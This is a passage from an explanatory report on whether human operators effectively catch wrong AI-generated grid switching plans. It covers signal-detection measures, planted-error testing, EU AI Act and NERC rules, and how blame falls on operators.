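Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, which any spreadsheet can do. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell right plans from wrong ones. A positive c means she leans towards approving.

In the test above, operators rejected 24 of 30 wrong plans, so H is 80%. Suppose they also rejected 75 of the 750 correct plans, so F is 10%. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.22. The table compares this control room, North, with two others that took the same test.

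| Control room | Wrong plans rejected | Right plans rejected | Ability (d′) | Leaning towards approval (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| East | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| West | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

East and West have the same detection rate but need different remedies. Operators in East can tell good plans from bad ones almost as well as those in North, but they reject a plan only when they are nearly certain it is bad. It might help to make rejecting as easy as approving, or to stop questioning people who reject a good plan. Operators in West have trouble telling good plans from bad ones, so they need better evidence on the screen or more practice.

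Some leaning towards approval is sensible when the software is usually right. The best threshold is

c = ln((1 − p) × R / (p × (C − W))) / d′

In the earlier example for feeder A, wrongly rejecting a plan lost 40,000 customer minutes (R) and correctly rejecting one saved 450,000 (C − W). If 5% of plans are wrong and d′ is 2.1, the best value of c is 0.25, which is close to North's. If 2% are wrong, the best value rises to 0.70. An auditor should therefore not treat every missed error as a lapse, but East leans further towards approval than either error rate justifies.

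### Objections to planting errors

Operators who meet planted errors every month will check more carefully than they did before the tests began. This is good for training, but it makes the tests a poor measure of how carefully operators normally check. In the Berlin simulation described earlier, people who had seen the aid fail once were much better at rejecting its next wrong diagnosis.

The share of errors that people catch also depends on how common the errors are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated luggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later work by the same group attributed the effect mainly to a shift in the threshold rather than a loss of ability. A simulator session full of errors can likewise move operators from East's threshold to North's, raising their detection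 rate from 50% to 80% without improving their judgement.

A utility can reduce both problems by counting only the first planted error that each operator meets after a long gap, and treating the rest as training. A company with 12 operators will then have only 12 results, so it may have to pool them with its neighbours' results or accept a wide margin of error. It also cannot judge individuals from one result each, because an operator who catches 80% of wrong plans will still miss the planted one in one test out of five.

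Airports test screeners during real work with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was fictional. Testing operators on a live grid with faulty switching plans is much more dangerous. The utility could block a test plan so that approving it moved no switch, but the block might fail. Even if it worked, the test could distract an operator from a real disturbance or give her a false picture of the grid. She might also hesitate in a real emergency because she suspected a test.

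These are good reasons to keep planted errors in the simulator, but operators there know that no customer will lose power. The utility can use the live log to judge how much this affects their checking. If operators open the load display for feeder B in 95% of simulated approvals and 60% of live ones, the detection rate in the simulator is probably higher than the rate in live operation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

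Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

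This goes further than requiring a person to be present, because oversight would hardly be effective if the operator had no way to spot an error. But Article 14 sets no detection rate and does not require tests with wrong recommendations. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since students in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong advice even after being warned that the aid could fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the Act places the duty mainly on providers, pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause the bias, and creates an awareness requirement that is hard to enforce.

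Article 26 also requires the utility, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor could use those logs for the measures described above.

Article 14 covers AI in electricity supply only if the system is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed that term. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, probably including protection relays and much conventional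 restoration software.

Restoration software for feeder A that uses machine learning is a borderline case of a safety component. A wrong plan could energise a line while a crew is working on it, which is a reason to treat the software as one, although its purpose of shortening outages sounds like a matter of service quality.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026 according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), do not settle whether software that proposes switching plans is high-risk. In examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* page, the Commission treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes software that warns a control centre of a coming outage, after which the operator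 may switch loads. It reasons that such a tool does not act by itself, is only one precaution among several, and causes no outage if its warning is wrong. The last reason does not apply to a switching plan, which can cause an outage if the operator approves it.

If a company can argue that its software is not high-risk because an operator makes the decision, the operator's presence removes the legal duty to make the operator's oversight effective. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the conditions for infrastructure a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

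None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amending regulation extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model, so a supplier that sells its first unit in November 2027 can keep selling that design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This may matter in countries such as Sweden, where the transmission operator is a state agency.

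The Act already requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 it has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Separate EU rules for transmission grids also require companies to train and certify their real-time operators.

### North American standards and the joint guidance

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Under them, transmission operators must act to keep the grid reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Power plants and distribution companies must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. Companies must staff their real-time positions with certified operators and verify that these operators can perform their reliability tasks. If a control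 room manages limits that protect against cascading failures, its operators must also practise handling emergencies with a simulator or similar technology.

These rules require competent people with real authority, but no standard requires a company to test whether operators reject wrong recommendations. NERC's rules for automatic schemes are stricter about testing. A scheme that disconnects generators or customers after a specified event needs an outside review before it enters service, a new evaluation at least every five years, and a functional test at least every six years, or every 12 if its possible impact is limited. If a utility replaced such a scheme with software that waits for approval, it would not have to test the approver in the same way.

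NERC also acted on one lesson of the FirstEnergy blackout and now requires control rooms to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software fails. This addresses an omission error without relying on operators to suspect a fault when no alarms appear.

In a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, NERC presents these tools mainly as support for operators, who still make the decisions. The paper is advisory and creates no new duties.

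In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including grid switches. The guidance recommends keeping people in the loop for important decisions, building in ways to fail safely and training staff to keep their manual skills. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and using large language models to make safety decisions. It is not binding either, and it gives no measure of whether the person in the loop catches errors.

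| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Must a human be present? | Must the human be effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to AI safety components in electricity supply from 2 December 2027 | Yes, with the power to override | Yes in principle, but with no required test |
| EU AI Act, staff understanding of AI | In force | No | Companies must support learning but need not guarantee a result |
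| NERC reliability standards | In force for the high-voltage grid | Yes, with certification and authority | Operators must be competent at their tasks, with no test on wrong recommendations |
| NERC white paper, 2024 | Advice | Assumes that operators decide | No requirement |
| Joint agency guidance, 2025 | Advice | Recommended for important decisions | Encouraged through training and oversight, with no measure |

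### Who takes the blame

Rules that require a person to approve switching, but don't require conditions in which that person can succeed, may mainly determine who is at fault afterwards. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, even if that operator had little control over what happened.

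In 2022 Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by making flawed software seem safe enough to use and by shifting responsibility from the institutions that chose it to the staff who work with it. The economist Johannes Walter makes the same point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

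A 2018 crash in Arizona fits this criticism only partly. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US investigators gave her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore nearly all the legal blame for a failure that the company helped cause, but she could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

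Defenders of named responsibility reply that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students on a simulated flight task did make fewer omission and commission errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, though careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

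Professional operators already know that they are accountable for their switching, so requiring a signature on the prompt may change little. Accountability can make an operator more careful only about things she can affect. It cannot give her more time or reveal an error that none of her displays show.

Both sides could therefore accept that the operator answers for the checks she had the time and information to make, and that a named manager answers for the deadline, the staffing, the screen and the test results. Green similarly proposes that government agencies be required to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. A utility can produce that evidence by planting errors. If operators catch none of the planted plans that break the N-1 rule, and a manager still relies on their approval alone to stop such plans, the manager should answer for the next one that gets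 through.
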